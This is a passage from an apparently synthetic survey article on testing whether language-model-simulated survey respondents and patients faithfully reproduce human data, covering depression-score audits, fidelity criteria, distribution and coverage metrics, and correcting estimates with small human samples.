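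Whether this switching is a failure depends on what the answers are for. If a clinic entered one patient's details and recorded one answer, chance could decide whether it recommended treatment. But a researcher sampling a population needs the answers to vary, because people of the same race, gender and income do not all have the same symptoms. Based on the NHANES figures, two American adults picked at random would fall into different bands about 38 percent of the time. The amount of switching is therefore realistic for a population, even though the scores are not.

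Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely words, does not reliably remove the switching. The rate fell from 37 to 2 percent for GPT-4o-mini but only from 41 to 38 percent for GLM-4.7. A temperature of 0 can also hide real uncertainty. In 15 of the 48 combinations of model and cohort that Keough tested this way, at least a fifth of the answers at the default temperature had fallen on each side of the treatment threshold, which a single answer at temperature 0 would not show.

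### How much the benchmark explains

The size of the excess depends on which real people are used for comparison. Depression has become more common in the United States, and the average adult score rose from 2.98 in the 2005–2018 data to 3.97 in 2021–2023. Compared with the newer survey, the excess is 0.9 to 1.3 points smaller in each group. The smallest excess, for high-income personas, falls from 2.75 to 1.83.

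NHANES interviewers read the questions aloud until 2020, but participants have since answered on a computer. People report stigmatized symptoms more often when no interviewer is listening, so some of the rise since 2020 may come from the new method. The models' written answers resemble self-completed forms more than interviews, so the difference in method may also explain part of their excess over the older data.

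The prompt probably raised the scores. It described the task as simulating a "Standardized Patient", meaning an actor who plays a sick person in medical training, and the questionnaires as a clinical battery. A model could reasonably infer that the person was seeking care. Keough estimates that people visiting a primary care doctor average between 4.6 and 5.6 on the PHQ-8. The simulated average was 7.0, so 1.4 to 2.4 points of the excess would remain even if the models were simulating such patients. A non-clinical American online panel averaged about 6.4, only 0.6 points below the models, although such panels tend to attract people with more depressive symptoms.

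The claim that models overstate everyone's depression scores by about 4 points is therefore less certain than it first appears. The missing racial gaps are harder to explain this way, because a different setting or method would have to affect Black, Hispanic and White people differently. The clustering of scores would also remain with a different benchmark, but it is limited as evidence because each prompt described one person and never asked for 30 different people. Keough therefore makes no claim about whether the models reproduce the real amount of variation.

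The audit has no benchmark for transgender people. Simulated transgender women averaged 10.1 and simulated transgender men 9.9, compared with 7.4 for cisgender women and 6.6 for cisgender men. The gap between transgender and cisgender patients ranged from 0.8 points in GPT-4o-mini to 6.2 in Gemini 3 Flash. The US National Health Interview Survey asked about both depression and gender identity in 2022, but the agency that runs it released no file containing both and dropped the gender identity questions in 2025. Smaller surveys of transgender people exist, but they mostly recruit through clinics and advocacy groups, so they may overstate distress. Researchers therefore cannot tell which model is closest to the real gap, or whether all of them exaggerate it.

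The four models were also cheap, and were queried in December 2025 and January 2026. When Keough repeated part of the study eight months later, the average scores of 12 cohorts moved by only 0.23 points. The results were therefore stable for those models, but they may not hold for stronger ones.

### Studies that found good structure

Other research on synthetic depression questionnaires has been more encouraging. David Villarreal-Zegarra and Luciana Bellido-Boza reported in 2026 that generated answers to the PHQ-8, the nine-item PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, a similar anxiety questionnaire, fitted a standard factor model well. A factor model assumes that a hidden trait, such as depression, influences the answer to every question. In its simplest form, the answer to question $k$ is

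$$x_k = \lambda_k f + \varepsilon_k,$$

where $f$ is the person's level of depression, $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the question reflects it and $\varepsilon_k$ is everything else. If the answers and $f$ are on a standardized scale, the model predicts a correlation of $\lambda_j \lambda_k$ between questions $j$ and $k$. It fits well if the predicted correlations are close to the actual ones.

*PHDGPT* (De Duro, Improta and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 answer a 42-item questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress as a male or female PhD student or professor in 15 academic situations, such as preparing for an exam or falling out with an adviser. Each combination was repeated 300 times, for a total of 756,000 answers. The researchers grouped questions whose answers tended to rise and fall together, then compared the groups with those from 39,775 human respondents. The best match scored 80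 percent on a measure of how closely the groups corresponded. However, human answers separated the physical symptoms of anxiety from the emotional ones, and the model's answers as male professors did not.

These findings are consistent with Keough's, because correlations do not depend on how high the scores are. If a model added a point to everyone's answers and halved the differences between people, the correlations between questions would stay the same. A factor model would fit the generated answers just as well as the real ones, but the estimated number of people with depression would be wrong.

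When Keough fitted a one-factor model to groups of simulated patients, the quality of the fit depended on which language model simulated them. Keough measured fit by the typical difference between predicted and actual correlations, which researchers usually want to be below 0.08. This difference was 0.042 for real adults in NHANES. Of the 12 simulated groups tested for each language model, nine were below 0.08 with Gemini 3 Flash and nine with GLM-4.7, but none with DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o-mini. With a method better suited to answers on a four-point scale, the counts fell to six for Gemini and four for GLM. A study that used one of the better models could accurately report a good fit.

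High internal consistency, which Villarreal-Zegarra and Bellido-Boza also reported, can even be a sign of trouble. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, depends on the number of questions $K$ and the average correlation $\bar r$ between them:

$$\alpha = \frac{K\bar r}{1+(K-1)\bar r}.$$

For eight questions with an average correlation of 0.4, Cronbach's alpha is 0.84. If a generator's answers are uniform enough to raise the correlation to 0.7, alpha rises to 0.95. Researchers normally welcome a higher alpha, but here it would mean that the simulated patients answered more consistently than real patients do.

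*Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, a later review by Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and García-Serna (2026), lists risks of synthetic data that include respondents who vary too little and "face validity without structural validity", meaning questionnaires that look right but do not measure what they should. It concludes that generated responses cannot replace validation with people from the population a questionnaire is meant for.

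### Answers that agree too well

*Plausible but Not Valid* examined this excess consistency using a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, who answered 68 questions about their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. Thirty-seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then answered as 100 of those employees. Each prompt gave 11 facts about the person, such as age, job level and type of organization.

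The researchers scored how closely each set of answers resembled the human data, from 0 to 1. The real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89, and the best language model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a simple statistical method that copies the spread of answers to each question and the correlations between them, scored 0.82 when fitted to the answers of the other 163 employees. The copula had the advantage of using human answers, which the language models did not have, but a team that already has 163 human responses would gain little from a language model here.

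The generated answers stayed closer to the middle of the scale. The standard deviation of a single respondent's answers across the questions was 0.79 points for the models and 1.19 for people. Related subscales were also harder to tell apart in the generated data. By a common test, 67 percent of pairs were too similar to count as separate, compared with 33 percent in the human data.

The audit also raises doubts about how researchers judge factor structure. They often measure how closely two sets of factors match and treat a high score as proof that the structure is the same. For work engagement, the models averaged 0.86 out of 1, but randomly shuffling the questions still gave an average of 0.76, and 10 of the 37 models did no better than chance. The 80 percent match in De Duro and colleagues' study comes from a different measure, but a similar baseline would make it easier to interpret.

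To test the effect of demographic details, the researchers changed one fact about a persona and kept the rest. Changing an employee to a manager shifted the answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, in the same direction as the real difference of 0.46. Changing education shifted them by 0.33, compared with 0.44 for people, although that human figure rests on only 15 employees with secondary education. Changing gender shifted them by 0.06, while the human data showed no gender difference.

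An unsupported effect of 0.06 is trivial compared with the difference between managers and other staff, but it would matter more in research on racial differences in depression. The Black–White gap in NHANES is 0.33 points on a scale with a standard deviation of about 4, or roughly 0.08 standard deviations. An error of 0.06 could hide most of that gap or nearly double it.

The models' answers also contained spurious relationships. The researchers chose seven chains in which one attitude might affect another through a third, none of which had a detectable effect in the human data. Four of them appeared to be real in the models' pooled answers. A health researcher who used such data to look for causes of depression could find a convincing pathway that does not exist in patients.

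### Tests with stronger models

*The Average Patient* (2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on depression and other psychiatric questionnaires. Most prompts gave the severity of the illness, such as "moderate", instead of the person's demographic group. The paper compared each simulated patient with real people who had the same total score. This avoids the dispute over whether NHANES scores are too low, because both groups have equally severe symptoms.

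Real patients reach the same PHQ-9 total in different ways. For example, one may sleep badly and have lost interest in everything, while another feels worthless and cannot concentrate. For totals between 15 and 24, real people answered "not at all" to 10 to 15 percent of the questions, but the models did so for at most 4.5 percent. The models reported all eight main symptoms in at least 99 percent of their sets of answers, compared with roughly half of real people. Two sets of answers from the same model differed 3 to 8.6 times less than those of two real people with the same total.

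The models also overstated severity. When told that a patient was mildly depressed, they gave a median score of 12, although the mild range is 5 to 9. When the researchers told two of the models only that the symptoms had a mild effect on daily life, 94 to 98 percent of the scores were still above the mild range. The researchers' second wording avoided the term "mildly depressed", which a model might read as a diagnosis that usually requires a score of at least 10. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models played five patients from published cases, and all six scored the patients as more ill than they were.

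Both depression studies fit what *The Average Patient* calls the average-patient hypothesis, that the model gives each question the typical answer for the person described. When the prompt names a demographic group, the typical patient has mild symptoms of everything, and severe cases disappear. When it says "severe", the median score is 25 out of 27. Severe cases are therefore missing from Keough's data because a demographic description alone rarely produces them, although models can write them.

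People who imitate patients underuse the answer "not at all" less than the models do. In an existing study of post-traumatic symptoms, 39 healthy students pretended to have been injured to get money off their tuition. They answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores. The models, told to play an injured student, did so at most 37% as often. The groups were small, but the difference is large.

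Larger versions of the same model did not reliably produce more varied patients, and none of the 52 combinations of model and settings tested, including some with extended reasoning, reached more than 57 percent of the real variation. In the Lithuanian survey, newer models were not consistently better either. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.74, below the 0.79 of Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.61, near the bottom. Neither depression study included the largest models released in the second half of 2026, which could do better, but nothing in the trend so far suggests that greater ability alone is enough.

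Giving the model real data helped most. Telling it that people with the same severity differ raised the variation from 16 to 29 percent of the real amount, and showing it five real answer sheets raised it to 48 percent. In simulated interviews, the researchers gave the model a real person's answers from NHANES and asked it only to put those symptoms into words, which recovered between half and two thirds of the variation among the real people. This method also let them test whether an automated interviewer noticed when a symptom was absent, which they could not do with patients who had every symptom.

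## Ways of testing algorithmic fidelity

Keough could measure the error in simulated depression scores only because a national survey had already asked real people the same questions. Most tests of algorithmic fidelity need similar human data for comparison. The tests differ in what they compare, and a generator can pass one and fail another.

### Silicon samples from real backstories

Argyle and colleagues based each simulated respondent on a real survey participant. They turned the participant's survey record into a short first-person backstory, with lines such as "Racially, I am white. I am male. Financially, I am upper-class", and had GPT-3 continue it with an answer.

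This method addresses a known problem, which is that some kinds of people write far more of a model's training text than others. Let $B$ be a backstory and $V$ an answer. The share of people who give the answer is

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B).$$

A representative survey supplies $P(B)$, the real mix of backstories, and the model supplies $P(V \mid B)$. This corrects the makeup of the sample, but the result is right only if the model answers accurately for each kind of person.

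In the first of three studies, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Republicans or Democrats, as human participants had done. The researchers then recruited 2,873 people, who judged 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's to be written by humans. These readers guessed the writer's political side correctly for 60.1 percent of the human lists and 52.8 percent of GPT-3's, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

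The second study used participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. For 2012, GPT-3 predicted an average probability of 39.1 percent that participants would vote for Mitt Romney, and 40.4 percent reported voting for him. The correlation between predicted and reported votes was 0.90 in 2012 and 0.94 in 2020, although GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. In the third study, GPT-3 used 11 of a person's answers to predict a twelfth. The links between answers were almost as strong as in the human data, differing by an average of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

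Voting is an unusually favorable subject for this test because the backstories included party and ideology, which nearly determine an American's vote. The correlation between simulated and actual votes was at least 0.99 in every election for strong partisans, but 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02 in successive elections for people with no party. Race, age and income do not determine whether someone is depressed, so simulating a patient from those traits is more like simulating an independent than a partisan.

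Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for algorithmic fidelity. These could be applied, for example, to a depression interview in which a model speaks as a 45-year-old Latino man who became depressed after losing his warehouse job.

- Indistinguishability, which they call a social science Turing test, means that clinicians who read his transcript among real ones would judge it human as often as the others.
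- Backward continuity means that a reader can infer key parts of the prompt from the response, for example that the speaker is a middle-aged man who is out of work.
- Forward continuity means that the response follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content. He should not mention next week's shifts or answer in bullet points.
- Pattern correspondence concerns many interviews together. If real patients who have lost a job mention money twice as often as those in work, generated patients should too.

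The researchers ask for repeated support for each criterion across several datasets, measures and groups, but they set no numerical thresholds, so two teams could reach different verdicts on the same output.

### Interviews

*Framework-based qualitative analysis of free responses of Large Language Models* (Amirova, Fteropoulli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the criteria to health interviews. An earlier study had asked 16 heart failure patients in London, all aged 70 or over, what helped them be physically active and what prevented it. Amirova and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play 32 patients, half active and half sedentary, who matched the real ones in age, gender, other illnesses and whether they lived in a city.

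The researchers used framework analysis, in which coders sort each statement into the categories of an existing scheme. Their scheme had 14 influences on behavior, such as goals, emotion and social influences. The same six influences mattered most to real and simulated patients, but the details differed. Real patients avoided exercise because it brought on pain and breathlessness, and exercised out of habit or boredom. Simulated patients lost motivation when they missed their goals.

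Most of the simulated patients also quoted the World Health Organization's exercise guidelines word for word, including the recommended minutes per week. This is hyper-accuracy distortion, in which an answer is correct but implausible for the person being simulated. A simulated patient with depression who listed the DSM-5 symptoms in order would show the same failure. Amirova and colleagues suggest this may happen because the training text contains more clinical writing than patients' accounts, or because developers trained the model to avoid medical misinformation.

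Simulated patients never strayed from the topic and were always friendly and optimistic, whereas 12 of the 16 real patients were polite but neutral. Most real patients brought up retirement, but none of the simulated patients did, although their ages made it an obvious subject. The researchers concluded that GPT-3.5 was not faithful enough for this research. They repeated some interviews with GPT-4 and found the same beliefs, and the responses also contained stage directions such as "Nods thoughtfully".

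The model did pass on backward continuity, but stereotyped answers make this test easier to pass. One simulated patient, Robert, opened his interview by reciting his age, all his diagnoses and the fact that he lived in the countryside. A reader could easily reconstruct his prompt, or that of a Black persona whose every answer concerned racism. Researchers should therefore also measure how much readers can infer from real transcripts, as Argyle and colleagues did, and fail synthetic text that reveals far more about the speaker.

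The human interviews took place over two years, and the researchers stopped recruiting when further interviews produced no new ideas. Sixteen interviews are enough to reveal a missing theme, but not to tell whether 30 or 50 percent of patients share a belief. Comparing topics and word categories, as Mori and colleagues did, can cover thousands of texts but reveals little about tone or plausibility.

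### Distributions of answers

With questionnaires, researchers can compare the share of people who give each answer with the share of personas who do. The Wasserstein distance, which Arif Khan and colleagues used for ratings of social groups, adds up the gaps between the two sets of cumulative shares.

| Answer | People | Model | Gap between cumulative shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not at all | 60% | 30% | 0.30 |
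| 1, several days | 20% | 55% | 0.05 |
| 2, more than half the days | 10% | 15% | 0.10 |
| 3, nearly every day | 10% | 0% | 0 |

The distance is 0.45 points, although the averages (0.70 and 0.85) differ by only 0.15. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why this measure suits ordered answers. Moving a person from "several days" to "not at all" adds less to the distance than moving them from "nearly every day" to "not at all", whereas some other common measures count the two errors equally.

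*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) uses a squared version of the distance, which separates three kinds of error:

$$W_2^2 = (\mu_F-\mu_G)^2 + (\sigma_F-\sigma_G)^2 + 2\sigma_F\sigma_G(1-\rho).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations of the two sets of answers, and $\rho$ measures how similar their shapes are. In the example, the total is 0.45, of which about 0.02 comes from the difference in averages, 0.12 from the difference in spread and 0.30 from the difference in shape. Shifting and rescaling the model's answers to match the human average and spread would remove the first two errors. But widening their spread would raise the shape error to about 0.47, so the total would be no smaller than before.

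Two samples of real people also differ by chance, so the distance between synthetic and human answers means little without knowing how far apart two human samples would be. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* reports that two random halves of a human sample were 0.05 apart on a scale of belief in a just world, while silicon samples were on average 0.19 from the human answers. For the low-mood question above, two random groups of 200 people would typically be about 0.09 apart. Two groups of 17, the number of Black patients in the example of 200 interviews, would typically be about 0.3 apart.

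The Wasserstein distance also largely overlooks rare answers. If a model matched people's answers exactly, except that it replaced every "nearly every day" with "more than half the days", the distance would be 0.10, about the same as between two samples of 200 real people. Yet the generated data would contain nobody with the most persistent low mood.

### Rare answers

Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, proposes counting the answers that no simulated respondent gives. Doudkin, who works for the company Minds AI Labs, created panels of up to 500 personas, each based on four demographic facts, and had them answer check-all-that-apply questions from American and German surveys. Across three sets of questions and several models, 66 of 128 answer options were never chosen. With two of five models, no simulated American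 had visited an emergency room, although 22.1 percent of real respondents had.

Interpreting the number of unused answer options requires human data, although counting them does not. The panels contained only 57 to 120 distinct personas, and repeated answers from the same persona were nearly identical. If 57 people answered independently, an option that 22 percent of people choose would go unused less than once in a million times, while an option that 2.5 percent choose would go unused about a quarter of the time. Researchers therefore need to know roughly how common an answer is among real people before treating its absence as an error. Suicidal thoughts were missing from all 3,120 HEADROOM posts, and a rough estimate of how common they are among depressed patients is enough to treat that absence as an error.

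When each persona in Doudkin's panels gave a probability for every option instead of choosing an answer, no option went unused, and in most comparisons the percentages came closer to the survey's. But asking the models directly for the national percentages, without personas, was more accurate than the original panels in all nine comparisons, with an average error of 6.3 points compared with 12.4. Close agreement with published figures may therefore show only that a model can estimate or recall them.

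### Whole respondents

Synthetic data can match how often real patients give each answer but get the combinations of answers wrong. Suppose half of real patients have both insomnia and guilt, and the other half have neither. If half of the generated patients have only insomnia and the other half have only guilt, each symptom is as common as in the real data, but no generated patient has the same combination of symptoms as a real one.

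Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, introduced two measures that detect this. They treat each respondent as a list of answers, and the distance between two respondents is their average difference per question. For each person in the human sample $H$, they find the nearest respondent in the generated sample $G$. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, $d^{95}_{H\to G}$, and divide it by the same figure for the distance from each person to the nearest other person. The result is the respondent coverage gap,

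$$\text{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{H\to G}}{d^{95}_{H\to H}}.$$

The off-support ratio reverses the search, so it starts from each generated respondent and looks for the nearest person:

$$\text{OSR} = \frac{d^{95}_{G\to H}}{d^{95}_{H\to H}}.$$

The coverage gap and the off-support ratio would both be about 1 if the generated sample were a second sample of people. A coverage gap above 1 means some real people have no close counterpart in the generated sample. An off-support ratio above 1 means some generated respondents are unlike anyone in the human sample. When the coverage gap is above 1 and the off-support ratio is below 1, the generated respondents cluster around typical people and leave out the rest.

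Kumagae and Kaneko tested six models on 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans, using groups of at least 100 people. The table shows the coverage gaps. The last two rows show simple statistical methods that the researchers fitted to data from the same people.

| Generator | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| A second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
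| Each answer drawn separately from the human percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula, which also copies links between questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models covered real people less well than a method that treated each person's answers as unrelated. Llama 3.3 70B contracted, with off-support ratios of 0.72 and 0.85, while Qwen3.5 9B had a ratio of 1.21 on the election survey. The stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reduced the gap in most cases but never matched the copula. The gap was still above 1 when three of the models generated 10,000 respondents instead of 100.

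Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, found a similar pattern with GPT-5.4 and 2,012 respondents in Singapore. The model's averages were moderately accurate, but its answers varied too little and the relationships between opinions differed from those in the human data.

Because the coverage gap uses the 95th percentile, it can miss the 5 percent of people who are hardest to match. If 4 percent of patients had attempted suicide and no generated patient had, the coverage gap might not change. It also does not treat missing answers as a feature to reproduce. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that synthetic populations should also match people's skipped questions and contradictory answers. This matters for a subject like suicide, which many patients avoid.

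Filling in a particular patient's missing answer requires a stricter test, because the generated answer has to match what that patient would have said. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, recommend choosing tests by intended use, since success on one does not imply success on another. In their study of European attitudes to AI, conventional models trained on the survey predicted individuals' answers best, but their predictions varied too little. Some language models reproduced the variation better but predicted individuals' answers worse.

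High accuracy on individual labels does not guarantee a correct analysis either. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a simulation in which a model's labels were 90 percent accurate. When the researchers analyzed the labels as if people had supplied them, the estimate was off by about 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. This can happen when errors are more common in one group than another, which distorts the difference under study.

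### Usefulness for training

For text that will train software, the most direct test is to train a classifier on generated text and score it on human text, as Kang and colleagues did. The team also needs a classifier trained on human text for comparison, and separate scores for each group of patients. If $S_g$ is the score on human test cases from group $g$, the loss for that group is

$$L_g = S_g(\text{trained on human text}) - S_g(\text{trained on generated text}).$$

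Andrey and colleagues' fairness standard requires $L_g$ to be the same for every group. Pooled scores like those Ghanadian and colleagues reported for suicide detection cannot show whether $L_g$ differs between groups.

Scoring by group takes a lot of human text. If a classifier finds 80 percent of the suicidal posts by White users and 65 percent of those by Black users, a team needs about 140 suicidal posts from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If one post in ten is suicidal, annotators must label about 1,400 posts per group. The UMD test set has 110 suicidal users in total.

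This test catches text that is useless for training, even if it reads well, but text that describes patients inaccurately can still pass.

### Stability

A small change to a prompt should not reverse a finding. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested this with the European Social Survey. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 42 questions as 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. Most prompts gave the answer scale only as numbers, such as 0 to 10.

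In this format, Qwen tended to rank the countries in reverse on 11 questions. Ten of these were among the 13 questions whose numbers run against the direction of the wording, such as those where a low number means strong agreement. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the correlation with the real country averages was −0.82. The reversed questions also included some about health, income and safety.

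Wang then repeated 22 of the questions with the two ends of the scale named in words. Under the numeric format, adding a persona's country to the prompt had improved the rankings on ordinary questions and worsened them on reversed ones. With the ends named, adding the country improved the rankings on 8 of the 10 reversed questions in the main comparison, and the difference between the two kinds of question disappeared. The model's associations with each country were roughly right, but it had apparently read the scale backwards. Some depression questionnaires mix statements about sadness with statements about happiness, so the same error could make the healthiest group look the most depressed.

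Simulated answers can produce a correct ranking and still predict individuals' answers poorly. Within countries, the typical correlation between a simulated answer and the real person's was at most 0.03, compared with 0.21 for a simple regression on five demographic variables.

*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) found that wording can also change the sign of a health result. With the model Terra, the simulated difference in loneliness between older and younger French adults was 0.50 under one framing of the task and −0.82 under another. In *The threat of analytic flexibility*, the Wasserstein distance between simulated and human responses on the just-world scale ranged from about 0.04 to 0.36 across prompts and settings. The best setting was as close to people as people were to each other, so a team that tried many settings and reported only the best would appear to have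 validated its silicon sample.

Researchers can run a stability test without human data, but they need human answers to know which version is right. The test also misses consistent errors. When Keough repeated part of the depression audit eight months later, the scores were almost the same and still too high.

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) points out that people answer inconsistently, so a model that always answers consistently is a poor imitation. One way to account for this is to measure how consistent people are and use that as the baseline for the model. A study described in *This human study did not involve human subjects* interviewed about 1,000 people and asked them to answer a survey twice, two weeks apart. Simulations built from the interviews matched people's original answers 85 percent as well as the people did when they retook the survey.

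### What each test needs

| Test | Failure it catches | Failure it misses | Human data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded interviews | Implausible knowledge or tone, missing themes | Themes that occur at the wrong rate | About 16 interviews from a fairly uniform population |
| Wasserstein distance | Wrong average, spread or shape | Rare answers, impossible combinations of answers | Hundreds of answers per group |
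| Count of unused answers | Answers that no persona gives | Answers given too often or too rarely | None to count, a rough frequency to interpret |
| Coverage gap and off-support ratio | Missing kinds of people, unreal combinations of answers | The 5 percent who are hardest to match | About 100 completed questionnaires per group |
| Training on generated text and testing on human text | Text that trains poor software for a group | Inaccurate descriptions of patients | Over 100 positive cases per group, plus human training text |
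| Changed format or wording | Results that depend on the prompt | Errors that are the same every time | None to detect a change, some to find the right version |

### The circularity problem

Researchers need human data to check fidelity, but they most want a substitute where they have none. A team with 100 completed questionnaires from Black patients can test a generator's Black personas, but it needs them less than a team with 17, which cannot test them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* similarly argues that a researcher who could be sure a model's errors did not affect a statistical estimate would no longer need the simulation.

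Tests that use no human data can only rule models out. With little effort, a team can discard a model that never mentions suicide or that reverses its ranking of groups when the scale changes, but a model that passes may still be wrong about everything the team wants to know.

One proposed test of fidelity is to have the model answer a related question that people have already answered. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three language models each person's answers to 28 questions from a Taiwanese election survey and had them predict that person's answers to 14 others. The best model was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for always choosing the most common answer and 58 percent for a random forest, a conventional statistical model, trained on about 960 people from the same survey.

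But accuracy varied widely by subject. The language models averaged 67 percent on which party would best improve welfare and only 23 percent on whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification with China. The random forest reached 56 percent on that question, so people's other answers contained enough information to do better. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models evasive on Taiwan's most sensitive political question. Suicide is likely to trigger similar caution, so accuracy on sleep or appetite would be weak evidence of accuracy on suicidal thoughts. The prompts also included the survey's overall answer percentages, which a team without human data would not have.

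*This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a large replication project in which models reproduced 77 percent of the main effects in human experiments, but only 42 percent in experiments on socially sensitive topics such as race or gender.

Testing on a neighboring group has a different weakness, which is that it assumes the model's error is the same for both groups. For example, a team with depression scores from White patients but not from Black patients might measure the model's error for White personas and assume the same error for Black personas. The team could instead assume that Black patients score the same as White patients, which requires no model.

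The table compares the two assumptions using Keough's figures. The second column is each group's simulated average minus the White error of 4.24 points, and the third is the real White average for every group.

| Group | Real average | Simulated average minus White error | White average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.24 | 2.77 | 2.91 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | 2.87 | 2.91 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 1.84 | 2.91 |

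The White average is closer to the truth for Black and Hispanic adults, and the adjusted simulation is closer for Asian adults. The team could not have known which method to trust for each group without data from that group.

In Wang's study, averaging the answers of a country's regional neighbors predicted its own answers more accurately than Qwen did on 41 of 42 questions, with a typical error of 0.056 compared with 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger models might do better than the two Wang tested. Doudkin found a similar limit for small demographic groups whose survey results were unpublished. Neither simulated panels nor direct questions to the models gave more accurate estimates than the national percentages.

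Amirova and colleagues accept that fidelity may carry over to similar populations but say that nobody knows how similar they must be. Their patients were from London, a population that probably contributed more to GPT-3.5's training text than most, and the model still failed. They expect worse results for groups that contributed less text.

A model may also have memorized published results from human data that predate it. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) avoids this by registering predictions in advance and comparing them with a later wave of a human survey. One failure was obvious before any comparison, because every simulated respondent answered "Never" when asked how often they rode a bike. This kind of test shows whether a model can predict new answers, but researchers still have to collect those answers from people.

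In the most promising approach, described in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, researchers list every question they care about and collect human answers to a random sample of them. They use part of the sample to choose the best prompt and the rest to measure its error. Because the sample is random, the measured error is a fair estimate of the error on the whole list, with a confidence interval, even if the model has memorized some of the questions.

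A health research team could list every pairing of a question with a patient group. With 30 questions and 8 groups, there are 240 pairs, and the team might collect human answers for 40 of them, drawn at random. On average, five of the 40 would involve Black patients, so the team would have to recruit Black patients for only a few questions. The team could then estimate the LLM's average error over all 240 pairs, but the error for any single pair could be much larger. If the team left a group out of the draw because its members were hard to recruit, the estimate would no longer cover that group.

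## Correcting generated answers with a small human sample

A researcher can use a small random sample of human answers to estimate a model's average error and subtract it, which statisticians call rectification. Unlike simply pooling human and generated answers, this gives a valid estimate however biased the model is. How much the model adds to the human answers depends on how well it predicts individual people's answers, and for health questions the gain has usually been small.

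### Subtracting the error

Suppose the researcher from the earlier example has interviewed 200 people with depression about their main source of stress. A health service has the age, sex, race and income of 10,000 other patients from the same population, but nobody has asked them this question. The correction takes four steps.

1. The model predicts the answer of each of the 10,000 patients from their background. It predicts that 40 percent would name money.
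2. The model predicts the answers of the 200 interviewees in the same way, without access to what they said. It predicts 38 percent.
3. The researcher compares this prediction with the interviews, in which 28 percent named money. The model's figure is 10 points too high.
4. The researcher subtracts 10 points from the figure for the 10,000 patients, which gives 30 percent.

The interviews alone would have given an estimate of 28 percent. The other 2 points come from the difference between the model's two predictions, 40 and 38 percent. Perhaps the sample included too few people with low incomes, who the model predicts will worry about money, and the correction makes up for the shortage.

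Let $\bar y$ be the average answer of the $n$ interviewees, counting 1 for money and 0 for anything else. Let $\bar f_{\text{int}}$ be the model's average prediction for the same interviewees, and $\bar f_{\text{rest}}$ its average prediction for the $N$ people whom nobody interviewed. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{rest}} - \bar f_{\text{int}}).$$

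The tuning weight $\lambda$ sets how much the predictions count. At 0 the estimate is the human average, and at 1 it is the result of the four steps above. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$ because both groups come from the same population and the same model predicts their answers, so the two averages in parentheses have the same expected value and the model's bias cancels. If a model predicts money for everyone, the difference in parentheses is zero and the estimate is the human average.

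*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proved that the resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about the model. *PPI++* (2023) added the tuning weight $\lambda$. Sociologists call the same approach the mixed-subjects design when they apply it to human and simulated participants. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which is equivalent to setting $\lambda = 1$ in the simplest case. It also lets researchers sample some people at higher rates than others, for example by interviewing extra Black patients, as long as they know the selection probabilities and weight the errors accordingly.

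Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians used the same formulas before language models existed, under the names "difference estimator" and "generalized regression estimator".

### The ceiling on the gain

Let $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_f$ be the standard deviations of the real and predicted answers, and $r$ the correlation between them across people. The variance of the corrected estimate is

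$$\frac{\lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda r\sigma_y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n}.$$

Generating more answers shrinks only the first term, which is negligible once $N$ is much larger than $n$. The second term is smallest when $\lambda = r\sigma_y/\sigma_f$, and the variance is then

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\,(1-r^2).$$

Human answers alone have a variance of $\sigma_y^2/n$. The effective sample size, the number of human answers that would give the same precision, is therefore $n/(1-r^2)$, and the proportional gain is

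$$\frac{1}{1-r^2} - 1.$$

If the correlation between generated and human answers is 0.35, $r^2$ is 0.1225. Combining 100 human answers with even a million simulated patients then gives about as much precision as 114 human answers alone.

The table shows what 100 human answers are worth at different correlations. The last column assumes that the predictions vary as much as the real answers.

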